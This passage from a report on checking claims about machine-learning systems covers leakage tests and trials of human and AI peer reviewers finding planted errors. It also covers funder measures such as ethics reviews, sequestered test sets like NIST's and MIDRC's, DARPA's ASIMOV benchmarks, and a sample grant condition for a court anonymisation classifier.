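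| Trivial baseline | Scores a constant answer or a one-line rule on the same test set | The model is hardly better |
| Suspicious inputs | Removes the most influential inputs, then tries each one alone | One input produces most of the score |

The search for duplicates usually takes the least work, because it doesn't require retraining the model. Suppose it shows that 20 of the 50 positive documents in the hypothetical test set have another version in the training set, and that the classifier found all of those but only 10 of the other 30. Its sensitivity on new judgments is then about 33%, not the 60% measured on the full test set.

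A reviewer checking the order of steps should start with those that use the labels, such as oversampling and choosing inputs, and check rescaling last.

Shuffling the labels removes the connection between inputs and outcomes, so a sound test should give a result close to chance. Accuracy is the wrong measure because a model that always gives the majority answer would still score 95% on the court's documents. One shuffle can give a high score by luck, especially with a small test set, so the reviewer should repeat the test with several different shuffles.

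In the schizophrenia studies, each person supplied many segments of a recording, so a reviewer who shuffles the labels has to give each person one random label and apply it to all of that person's segments. If the model can still predict these labels, it is recognising people. If the reviewer instead shuffles the labels segment by segment, one person's segments get different labels, so recognising that person doesn't help the model and the leak goes unnoticed. Shuffling cannot reveal an input that gives away the answer, such as a drug for high blood pressure, because the random labels no longer match the drug.

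A good baseline uses information the user already has. The court knows the parties' names, so a text search for them would probably reproduce the clerks' labels better than the classifier does. If so, the classifier has no advantage even on this proxy task, and the harder task of finding people whom readers could identify without a name remains untested. The baseline must also be fair. REFORMS warns that authors can make a new method look better by putting less effort into the old one.

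To find leakage, the reviewer needs to know how the data came about and whether each input would exist when someone needs the prediction. Suppose the court's website adds the line "superseded by a corrected version" to old judgments, and clerks often correct a judgment because a name was left in. The classifier could learn to flag that line, which does not exist before release. Deleting the line and retraining would show how much it contributed, but not whether it is leakage. A legitimate input can also cause a large drop in performance when removed if it is very informative, and a small drop may only mean that other inputs carry the same information.

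All five tests could therefore miss the main flaw in court decision prediction, which is using texts written after the ruling. A reviewer can catch this only by checking when each document was written.

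## Trials of reviewers, checklists and AI error finders

A test for leakage is useful only if a reviewer thinks to run it. To measure what reviewers catch, researchers plant errors in papers, send the papers out for review and count how many of the errors the reviewers report. This measures sensitivity, but measuring false alarms requires showing reviewers clean copies as well. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to notice than authors' real mistakes.

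### Human reviewers

Schroter and colleagues tested reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal, in a large trial published in 2008. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, an essay on peer review, they put nine major and five minor errors into three articles, and between 418 and 522 reviewers assessed each article. The average reviewer found between 2.6 and 3.0 of the nine major errors, or about 30%.

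If three reviewers each had an independent 30% chance of noticing an error, at least one would notice it 66% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because an error that is hard for one reviewer to notice tends to be hard for the others.

Training reviewers has not clearly improved their reports. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pools four randomised trials with 616 reviewers. The trained groups attended workshops, studied on their own, worked with a mentor or received editors' ratings of their reviews. On average, their reports were no better than those produced under the journals' usual procedure. Results varied considerably between trials and the confidence interval was wide, so training could still have a modest benefit.

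Reviewers also overlook what a paper leaves out. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers noticed only a fifth of the reporting gaps in a group of randomised trials. *Why training and specialization is needed for peer review* adds that they sometimes asked for inappropriate changes.

### Checklists and instructions

Checklists should help most with omissions because they name each item to report, but the evidence is limited. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* mentions one trial in which an extra review based on reporting guidelines may have improved papers slightly. Even a clear improvement in reporting could mean only that authors wrote more about the same study.

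Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, mention an experiment at NeurIPS 2024, a machine-learning conference, where a language model helped authors with the conference checklist. An assistant that is given only the paper and the authors' answers can request a fuller explanation, but it can't compare that explanation with the code. An author could meet such a request by rewording an answer without changing the study.

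Some authors change more than the wording after AI feedback. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, offered authors at two computer science conferences an AI review of their drafts before submission. In a survey at one conference, ICML, 87% of the 733 respondents said the tool had made their paper clearer, and 31% said they had run new experiments because of it. Only 65% considered its feedback mostly or entirely grounded in fact, and authors who liked the tool were probably more likely to answer.

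AI reviewers also work from instructions, and researchers can easily vary those. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning preprints. They gave the same models either a one-sentence request for a referee report or 978 lines of instructions. On the astrophysics papers, the long version raised the share of errors that Gemini 3.1 Pro found from 12% to 37%, but GPT-5.5 rose only from 60.5% to 61.3%. (It gained 17 points on the machine-learning papers.)

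On the astrophysics papers, the coding agent Claude Code scored 29% with the short request and 61% with the long instructions. It read each paper and replied in both cases, but with the long instructions it also wrote and ran 21 scripts to check the papers' contents. Instructions seem to help most when they prompt a check that the reviewer would otherwise skip.

### How much AI reviewers find

In an early experiment by Liu and Shah, described in *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025), language models found the planted error in 7 of 13 computer science papers. Later tests are larger:

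- Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, built a benchmark called SPOT from 83 published papers with 91 errors that the original authors had acknowledged.
- Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, planted 713 errors, each meant to invalidate a key claim.
- Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, ran a GPT-5 checker on 2,500 papers from three AI venues, and separately planted 90 errors in papers they had co-written.
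- Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers, partly by deleting information.

The table lists the best system in each test, newest first. Skepthical is Zubeldia and colleagues' own reviewing software, which combines models from three companies.

| Test | Best system | Errors found | Flags judged false, where measured | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
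| Zubeldia and colleagues, November 2026, astrophysics | Skepthical | 71% of 177 | 3% of 106 | Language models and software; a person checked detection on one paper |
| The same, machine learning | GPT-5.5 | 81% of 180 | 13% of 69 | The same |
| Litvak, November 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 71% of 100 | – | A language model, with spot checks |
| Biswas and colleagues, April 2026 | The AAAI-26 conference's system | 64% of 783 | – | A language model |
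| Bianchi and colleagues, December 2025 | GPT-5 checker | 60% of 90 | 17% of 316 | The study's authors |
| Xi and colleagues, November 2025 | GPT-5 | 39% of 713, with ten guesses per paper | – | Software |
| Son and colleagues, May 2025 | o3 | 21% of 91 | 94% | A language model, using the list of known errors |

Models have improved, but less than the table suggests, because the tests differ in difficulty. Google's tool, running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 26 of 29 mathematical errors taken from SPOT, while the same model found 16 in a single pass. That comparison is fair, but Jayaram and colleagues also list a previous best of 21.1%, which o3 scored on all of SPOT, including duplicated images and mislabelled reagents. In four attempts, o3 had already found 63% of the errors in equations and proofs.

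The share of false flags depends heavily on how researchers count them. Son and colleagues counted every flag outside their list of errors as false, although a published paper may contain other errors. Bianchi and colleagues confirmed 83% of the flags they examined, but they judged the flags themselves and drew them from 60 papers in which the checker had already flagged a potentially serious mistake.

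The 3% figure for Skepthical has a different weakness, because the tool was partly used to check its own output. Skepthical's mathematics module decided whether flags about mathematics were false, and those flags accounted for half of all false positives across the systems.

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. On a combined measure of correctness, significance and evidence, GPT-5.2 scored 60%, compared with 48% for each paper's top-rated human reviewer. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human reviewers, but their correct criticisms were more often important and well supported.

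The largest field test took place in late 2025, when AAAI-26 added an AI review to the human ones for all 22,977 papers that reached full review. In a survey, 54% of respondents found the AI reviews useful. Among reviewers and committee members, 49% said the AI had overlooked points a human would probably have caught, and only 14% said it had changed their evaluation of the paper. These figures reflect the opinions of people who chose to respond and don't measure whether the reviews were correct.

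Omissions remain the hardest errors to find. In Litvak's test, the systems together found 93 of the 100 errors, and the seven they missed were all deletions. Litvak had removed one paper's statement that the authors had reported every measure and exclusion, and no system flagged its absence. Compliance claims often depend on information that a paper leaves out, such as the sensitivity missing from the invented abstract about rule R.

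### Leakage and mismatched metrics

A swapped digit in a table is easier to recognise than leakage or a poor proxy. Varga (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?*, gave six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a 2021 gesture-recognition paper that reported 99% accuracy on recordings of six people. All six models concluded that the same people were probably in both the training and test sets. But the prompt asked whether the results were free of leakage, and the experiment covered only this one paper, so a program that always answered "leakage" would have done equally well.

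In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) used a language model to audit papers by AI systems that run whole research projects, looking for leakage, misused metrics and selective choice of benchmarks or results. The auditor was right 51% of the time when given only the paper, and 74% when also given the logs and code. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) reports 54% and 82% for what appears to be a later version of the same audit. Flawed and sound cases were balanced in that version, so the auditor did little better than chance with the paper alone.

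*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models recognise a bad experiment before anyone runs it. The study took experiment designs from published papers and made a second version of each with one flaw, such as a metric that doesn't match the claim. Claude Opus 5 picked the original in both presentation orders for 78% of 1,858 pairs, where guessing would give 25%. When it rated each design separately, as a reviewer would have to, it scored the original higher only 69% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

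These pairs were harder than average because the researchers had removed those that some models solved easily. Graduate-level reviewers judged some of the planted flaws debatable, and an estimated 86% of the pairs were valid. Only 2.8% of the pairs, about 52, involved leakage.

Some models chose badly because they treated openness about a flaw as a sign of rigour. One preferred a design with a "minor supervision leak" partly because the leak was "explicitly disclosed". Such a model might credit the court's team for disclosing its proxy instead of objecting to the proxy.

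### False alarms when few papers are flawed

Suppose a journal receives 1,000 papers, 50 of which have a fatal flaw, and an AI tool flags 80% of the flawed papers and 10% of the sound ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal flaw | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| No fatal flaw | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 30% of the flags are correct, for the same reason that most of the court classifier's flags were wrong. An editor who rejected every flagged paper would reject 95 sound papers along with 40 flawed ones, so sending all 135 to a statistician would be better.

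Luo and colleagues' auditor would do worse, even with access to logs and code. If half of its cases were flawed, its accuracy of 74% and F1 of 0.75 imply a sensitivity of about 78% and a specificity of about 70%. In a set where 5% of cases were flawed, about one in eight of its flags would be correct.

Combining tools finds more errors but also raises more false alarms. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) found that the best configuration caught 71.6% of planted errors and six models together caught 83.3%. If the journal in the example used three such tools, their mistakes were independent, and it acted whenever any one of them flagged a paper, it would catch nearly all 50 flawed papers. It would also flag about 257 sound ones, and precision would fall to 16%.

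If every comment counts as a flag, existing tools flag far more than 10% of sound papers. Bianchi and colleagues' checker found at least one mistake in 99.2% of the papers it checked, and Skepthical raised about seven flags per clean astrophysics paper. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, a GPT-5.5 reviewer averaged 16 comments on highly regarded papers and 22 on weak ones. Many of these comments may be correct but minor, so an editor needs to know which ones are serious.

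Severity labels only partly help with this. Bianchi and colleagues confirmed 263 mistakes. Human readers considered 86 of them potentially serious, and the checker had labeled 62 of those 86 the same way.

The base rate of errors can be high. At least 62% of published evaluations of EEG models for schizophrenia had leakage. If a tool with the same 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity checked those evaluations, about 93% of the papers it flagged would have leakage. Such a tool is better suited to auditing a field already under suspicion than to screening every submission to a journal.

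### Matching the method to the failure

Simple arithmetic can detect impossible scores and errors hidden by a majority class with less effort and less judgment than an AI reviewer. Detecting leakage requires code, logs and, where possible, the data. A checklist suits the search for omissions, though trials have yet to show how well it works.

A proxy is harder to judge, because the reviewer has to compare the label with the legal standard. An AI reviewer could help if it had to read that standard first. In the astrophysics test, Claude Code could have downloaded the cited papers but never did, and it found 27% of the planted citation errors. Skepthical, which has to open them, found 47%. Skepthical's advantage disappeared in machine learning, probably because the models' training had already covered that literature. Their training is less likely to have covered an obscure court rule than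 a famous machine-learning paper.

None of these trials tested whether reviewers notice an unsupported compliance claim. A trial could test this by taking papers with a modest conclusion, such as "the classifier found 30 of 50 documents", and changing that conclusion to "the classifier ensures compliance" in half of the copies. The researchers would then count how many reviewers object to each version.

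## What funders can require

A funder can set conditions before the researchers choose their labels, split their data and spend the grant, whereas a reviewer sees the compliance claim only afterwards. The funder can agree with the team on what would count as evidence, pay someone else to run the test, and hold back part of the money until the team has cooperated. It can also have a test set locked away before the project begins, while a reviewer who finds that a test set has leaked can only ask for a new one.

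Many funders already ask applicants how their work will affect society. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) argues that the questions focus on public benefit, so applicants have little reason to mention harms.

### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Since 2020, Stanford University's AI institute has withheld the money for certain grants until the winning researchers complete the Ethics and Society Review (ESR). They write a statement of about a page on the project's risks to society and how they will reduce them. At least two academics from different fields read the statement, and the panel either recommends funding or asks for a response.

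*ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the first 41 proposals. The panel sent back all six large grants and ten of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported every project. In a survey about the small grants, 58% of respondents said the review had influenced their design. In interviews covering 15 projects, only four people could name a concrete change they had made. One had changed the project's main research question to put privacy first.

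This is weak evidence of an effect. It relies on researchers' self-reports, and Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that they had no baseline and that a few people had applied because of the review.

The ESR asks researchers for reflection and commitments rather than measurements, although some researchers commit to measuring something. A team building AI tutors agreed to test them with diverse groups of learners, and a team working on remote sensing agreed to check its models' performance worldwide, particularly in Africa. In another case, the panel worried that employers could misuse a stress sensor, and it accepted a promise to explain the privacy features in every paper. Those explanations would not show whether the features work.

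Stanford HAI (2024), the university's AI institute, told the US National Science Foundation that by November 2024 the ESR had reviewed more than 160 proposals for over $67 million of research. Bias came up as a risk in 80% of projects, and errors by the tool or model in 34%. Stanford HAI did not report how many projects had changed or what any team had measured afterwards. It suggested that the foundation's reviewers ask whether each project has a way to evaluate potential harms, which is closer to asking for evidence of outcomes.

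Similarly, *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) reports that earlier studies of ethics reviews at AI conferences did not examine whether those reviews shaped the research.

### Ethics appraisal in Horizon Europe

Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, reviews far more projects. Applicants fill in a questionnaire, which now has a section on AI, and explain how they will handle each issue they identify. Experts then screen the proposals. Serious or complex cases go to at least four outside experts, according to *Ethics Appraisal Procedure* (Fernandez-Ranada, 2026). They can clear a project, set conditions or ask for more information.

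The University of Ljubljana's *Guide on Ethics Appraisal Procedure in Horizon Europe* (2026) explains that these conditions become obligations in the grant agreement. The European Commission can check whether they are being met during the project. It cannot fund a proposal that is rejected in a second assessment.

The European Commission can demand measurements, but it mostly asks for descriptions. Its *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* (2021) tells applicants that they "must demonstrate their technical robustness and safety". The checklist asks for explanations, details of measures against bias, and a risk assessment with a plan to reduce the risks, but not for an error rate or a number of test cases.

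The same guide covers the European Defence Fund. If a weapon has an autonomous mode for protecting itself, applicants must say whether it can "reliably distinguish between targets (threats) and non-targets". Answering that properly requires error rates. Under the checklist, applicants instead have to justify the need and explain how humans will keep control and how an ethics assessment will work.

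Horizon Europe's scientific evaluators come closer to examining evidence of outcomes. According to Karatzas (2022), they have to assess a proposed system's technical robustness, including its accuracy and reproducibility. But the system often doesn't exist yet at the proposal stage, so they can only judge the plan for building and testing it.

Better figures exist for the previous programme, Horizon 2020. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* (Buljan, Pina and Marušić, 2021) covers 8,482 proposals in line for funding, of which 4,936 (58%) received clearance only with conditions. Applicants had listed about 8,000 ethics issues in those proposals, and outside experts listed about 18,300. The experts raise issues that applicants leave out, though these figures don't show that every added issue mattered.

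Buljan and colleagues did not study whether the conditions changed the research. The questionnaire also had no AI category at the time. In two of the three funding schemes, researchers could meet over 99% of the conditions after signing the grant agreement, so a lot depended on whether anyone checked later.

### Test data that developers never see

A funder that wants measurements can require a test on data held by someone else. NIST, the US agency whose results the FTC used against IntelliVision, has long tested face recognition this way. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions*, set out the rules:

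- Developers send finished software, which NIST runs on its own computers and images.
- NIST provides no training images, and the software may not adapt to the test images.
- If the software tries to contact a server, NIST stops all tests for that organisation and deletes its test reports.
- Developers may submit only once every four months, partly to limit how fast they can tune their software to the test data.
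- NIST publishes the error rates, including those for specific population groups.

The tests are large enough to compare groups in detail. For a 2019 report on demographic differences, NIST tested nearly 200 algorithms on more than 18 million images. It has since renamed the programme but kept the submission procedures.

It is harder to say whether the testing improves the software. Machine Design, a trade magazine, reported on a NIST evaluation in which software had become 20 times better at searching photo databases since 2014. The test data make the improvement credible, but without a comparison nobody can tell how much the testing contributed to it.

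The Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC), funded by an institute of the US National Institutes of Health, reserves medical images in a similar way. *Sequestration of imaging studies in MIDRC* (2023) describes how the center makes about 80% of its images public and holds back 20% for testing, balancing the demographic mix of the two parts. By September 2023, the center had more than 29,000 imaging studies in reserve (MIDRC, 2023).

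According to *MIDRC mRALE Mastermind Grand Challenge*, MIDRC also sets aside part of each new group of cases, so the reserve keeps growing. The public and reserved images therefore come from the same sources. A good score on the reserve is strong evidence against leakage, but weaker evidence that a model will work at a hospital that contributed no cases.

Some public benchmarks, by contrast, publish their answer keys. The National Cancer Institute's *Validate and Test your DICOM De-Identification Algorithms Using the MIDI Benchmark*, for example, offered developers a test of software that removes personal details from medical images. Public answers are useful for finding bugs, but they make the test poor support for a privacy claim, because a team can adjust its software until it matches them.

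### ASIMOV

Many ethical standards have no accepted test, but a funder can pay researchers to develop one. DARPA, the US military's research agency, is doing this through its ASIMOV programme (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values). Its contractors develop benchmarks that rate how ethically difficult a situation is and how ready an autonomous weapon is to act in it. They use simulated scenes, for example with civilians close to a target. The programme does not build weapons.

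DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts in December 2024. One, with CoVar, is worth $8 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Military takes on question of when AI is the right thing*.

DARPA's call for proposals, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), sets numerical targets for the benchmarks themselves. A government team checks the results, and DARPA uses them to decide whether to keep funding a contractor.

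| Measure | Example in the call | Target, phase 1 | Target, phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage: share of scenarios that the benchmark can assess | 800 of 1,000, or 80% | 80% | 95% |
| Repeatability: share of slightly varied scenarios that get the same score | 30 of 50, or 60% | 68% | 95% |

ASIMOV's terms are much firmer than those Roberson and colleagues describe for Athena AI, another publicly funded project. ASIMOV's contractors know in advance what the government will measure, who will measure it and what the target is.

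The targets still leave a gap, because high repeatability would not show that a benchmark measures ethical difficulty. In the call's example, a benchmark is repeatable if it gives similar scenarios the same score, so one that rated every scenario "moderately difficult" would be 100% repeatable. Elsewhere the call requires the *correct* score, which rules this out, but then someone has to decide how difficult each scenario really is. The contractors propose the scoring method themselves, with advice from a group on ethics and law.

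DARPA also says the aim is to measure how weapons reason about ethical situations, not how well they detect or recognise objects. A weapon could do well on such a benchmark and still mistake civilians for combatants.

DARPA's programme page, *ASIMOV*, describes these aims but gives no results. The programme is scheduled to run for 24 months, so the final evaluation would fall around the end of 2026.

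### A sample grant condition

A funder could combine these tools by writing the test into the grant. A study published by the Naval Postgraduate School similarly proposes that defence purchasers turn ethical risks into "measurable and testable contractual obligations". The condition below is an invented example for the court's classifier, whose developers want to claim that it misses fewer than 1% of identifying judgments.

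Suppose a grant funds a classifier to find judgments that would break rule R, which forbids the court to publish a judgment from which a reader could identify a private party. As a proxy for whether a reader could identify someone, two people who did not build the classifier each spend up to ten minutes trying to identify the parties, with web access. A judgment is positive if either succeeds. The grantee expects 1% of judgments to be positive, and the tester measures the actual share in 3,000 randomly chosen judgments and uses it to calculate precision. The tester then adds known positive judgments until the test set contains 473 positives, all from separate disputes. The classifier passes if it misses no more than one. The funder chooses and pays the tester. The court sets the test judgments aside before the project starts, the grantee never sees them, and the tester runs the final version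 once. Whatever the result, the tester publishes the numbers of true and false positives and negatives, and describes each miss without identifying anyone. The funder holds back 20% of the grant until the grantee delivers the classifier for testing, but a bad result does not reduce the payment. If the classifier passes, the grantee may state that it misses fewer than 1% of identifying judgments, with 95% confidence, but may not state that it ensures compliance.

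A funder can require the team to commit to these facts before it knows which choices would make its results look better. Reporting checklists cover many of the same facts, but teams complete them only once a study is finished.

The figure of 473 positives comes from the earlier calculation for one permitted miss. Clause 4 allows known positives because, at a base rate of 1%, the tester would need about 47,300 random judgments to find 473. Known positives may be easier to detect than average, because a clerk or a complainant has already noticed them. The tester can partly check this against the 30 or so positives in the random sample.

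Clause 7 separates payment from the result because even a good classifier can fail. One that really misses 0.5% of identifying judgments is well within the limit, but has only about a 32% chance of missing at most one of 473. If failing cost the team money, the team would have a strong reason to argue for easier cases.

None of the programmes described above uses all of these terms, so their experience cannot show whether the condition would work. A large funder could test this by attaching the condition to a random half of its applied AI grants and comparing the compliance claims in papers from the two groups.

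### Objections

**Small teams don't have the time or money for this.** Labelling the court's test set would take up to about 1,150 hours of reading. Roberson and colleagues say that responsible innovation can take a lot of time and money. Even preparing software for an outside test may put teams off. More than 60 teams registered for one MIDRC challenge but only nine submitted final code, though there could be many reasons for that.

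The funder should pay for the test, and several projects can share one test set. NIST's face recognition test has been free and open to any organisation, according to NIST's *Concept, Evaluation Plan and API*. A team can also make a weaker claim, which takes less testing. To support a claim that the miss rate is below 5%, the tester needs 93 positive judgments instead of 473. A team that makes no compliance claim doesn't need this kind of test.

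**If the data are classified or personal,** the software can still be tested without showing them to its developers. Grother and colleagues explain that NIST's test images include child-exploitation material, which developers in most countries could not legally possess. A hospital or defence ministry could likewise run the software on its own computers and release only the counts. For a weapon, descriptions of individual misses might have to stay secret as well. Outsiders would still have to trust the tester, so the tester should not be the organisation that wants to use the system.

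**Developers will tune their systems to the test.** Limiting attempts and using a large test set both help. In the earlier example of 20 versions that guess at random, the best score would typically fall from about 59% on 100 cases to about 51% on 10,000. The sample condition allows a single run, and a team that fails would need fresh cases to try again.

Developers can aim at the proxy even when the test cases are hidden, because they know how the tester will label the judgments. The court's team could build a classifier that catches whatever a stranger can find online in ten minutes but misses details a neighbour would recognise. To check for this, the funder could pay people from the towns concerned to read a sample of the judgments the classifier did not flag, under a duty of confidentiality, and count how many parties these readers recognise.
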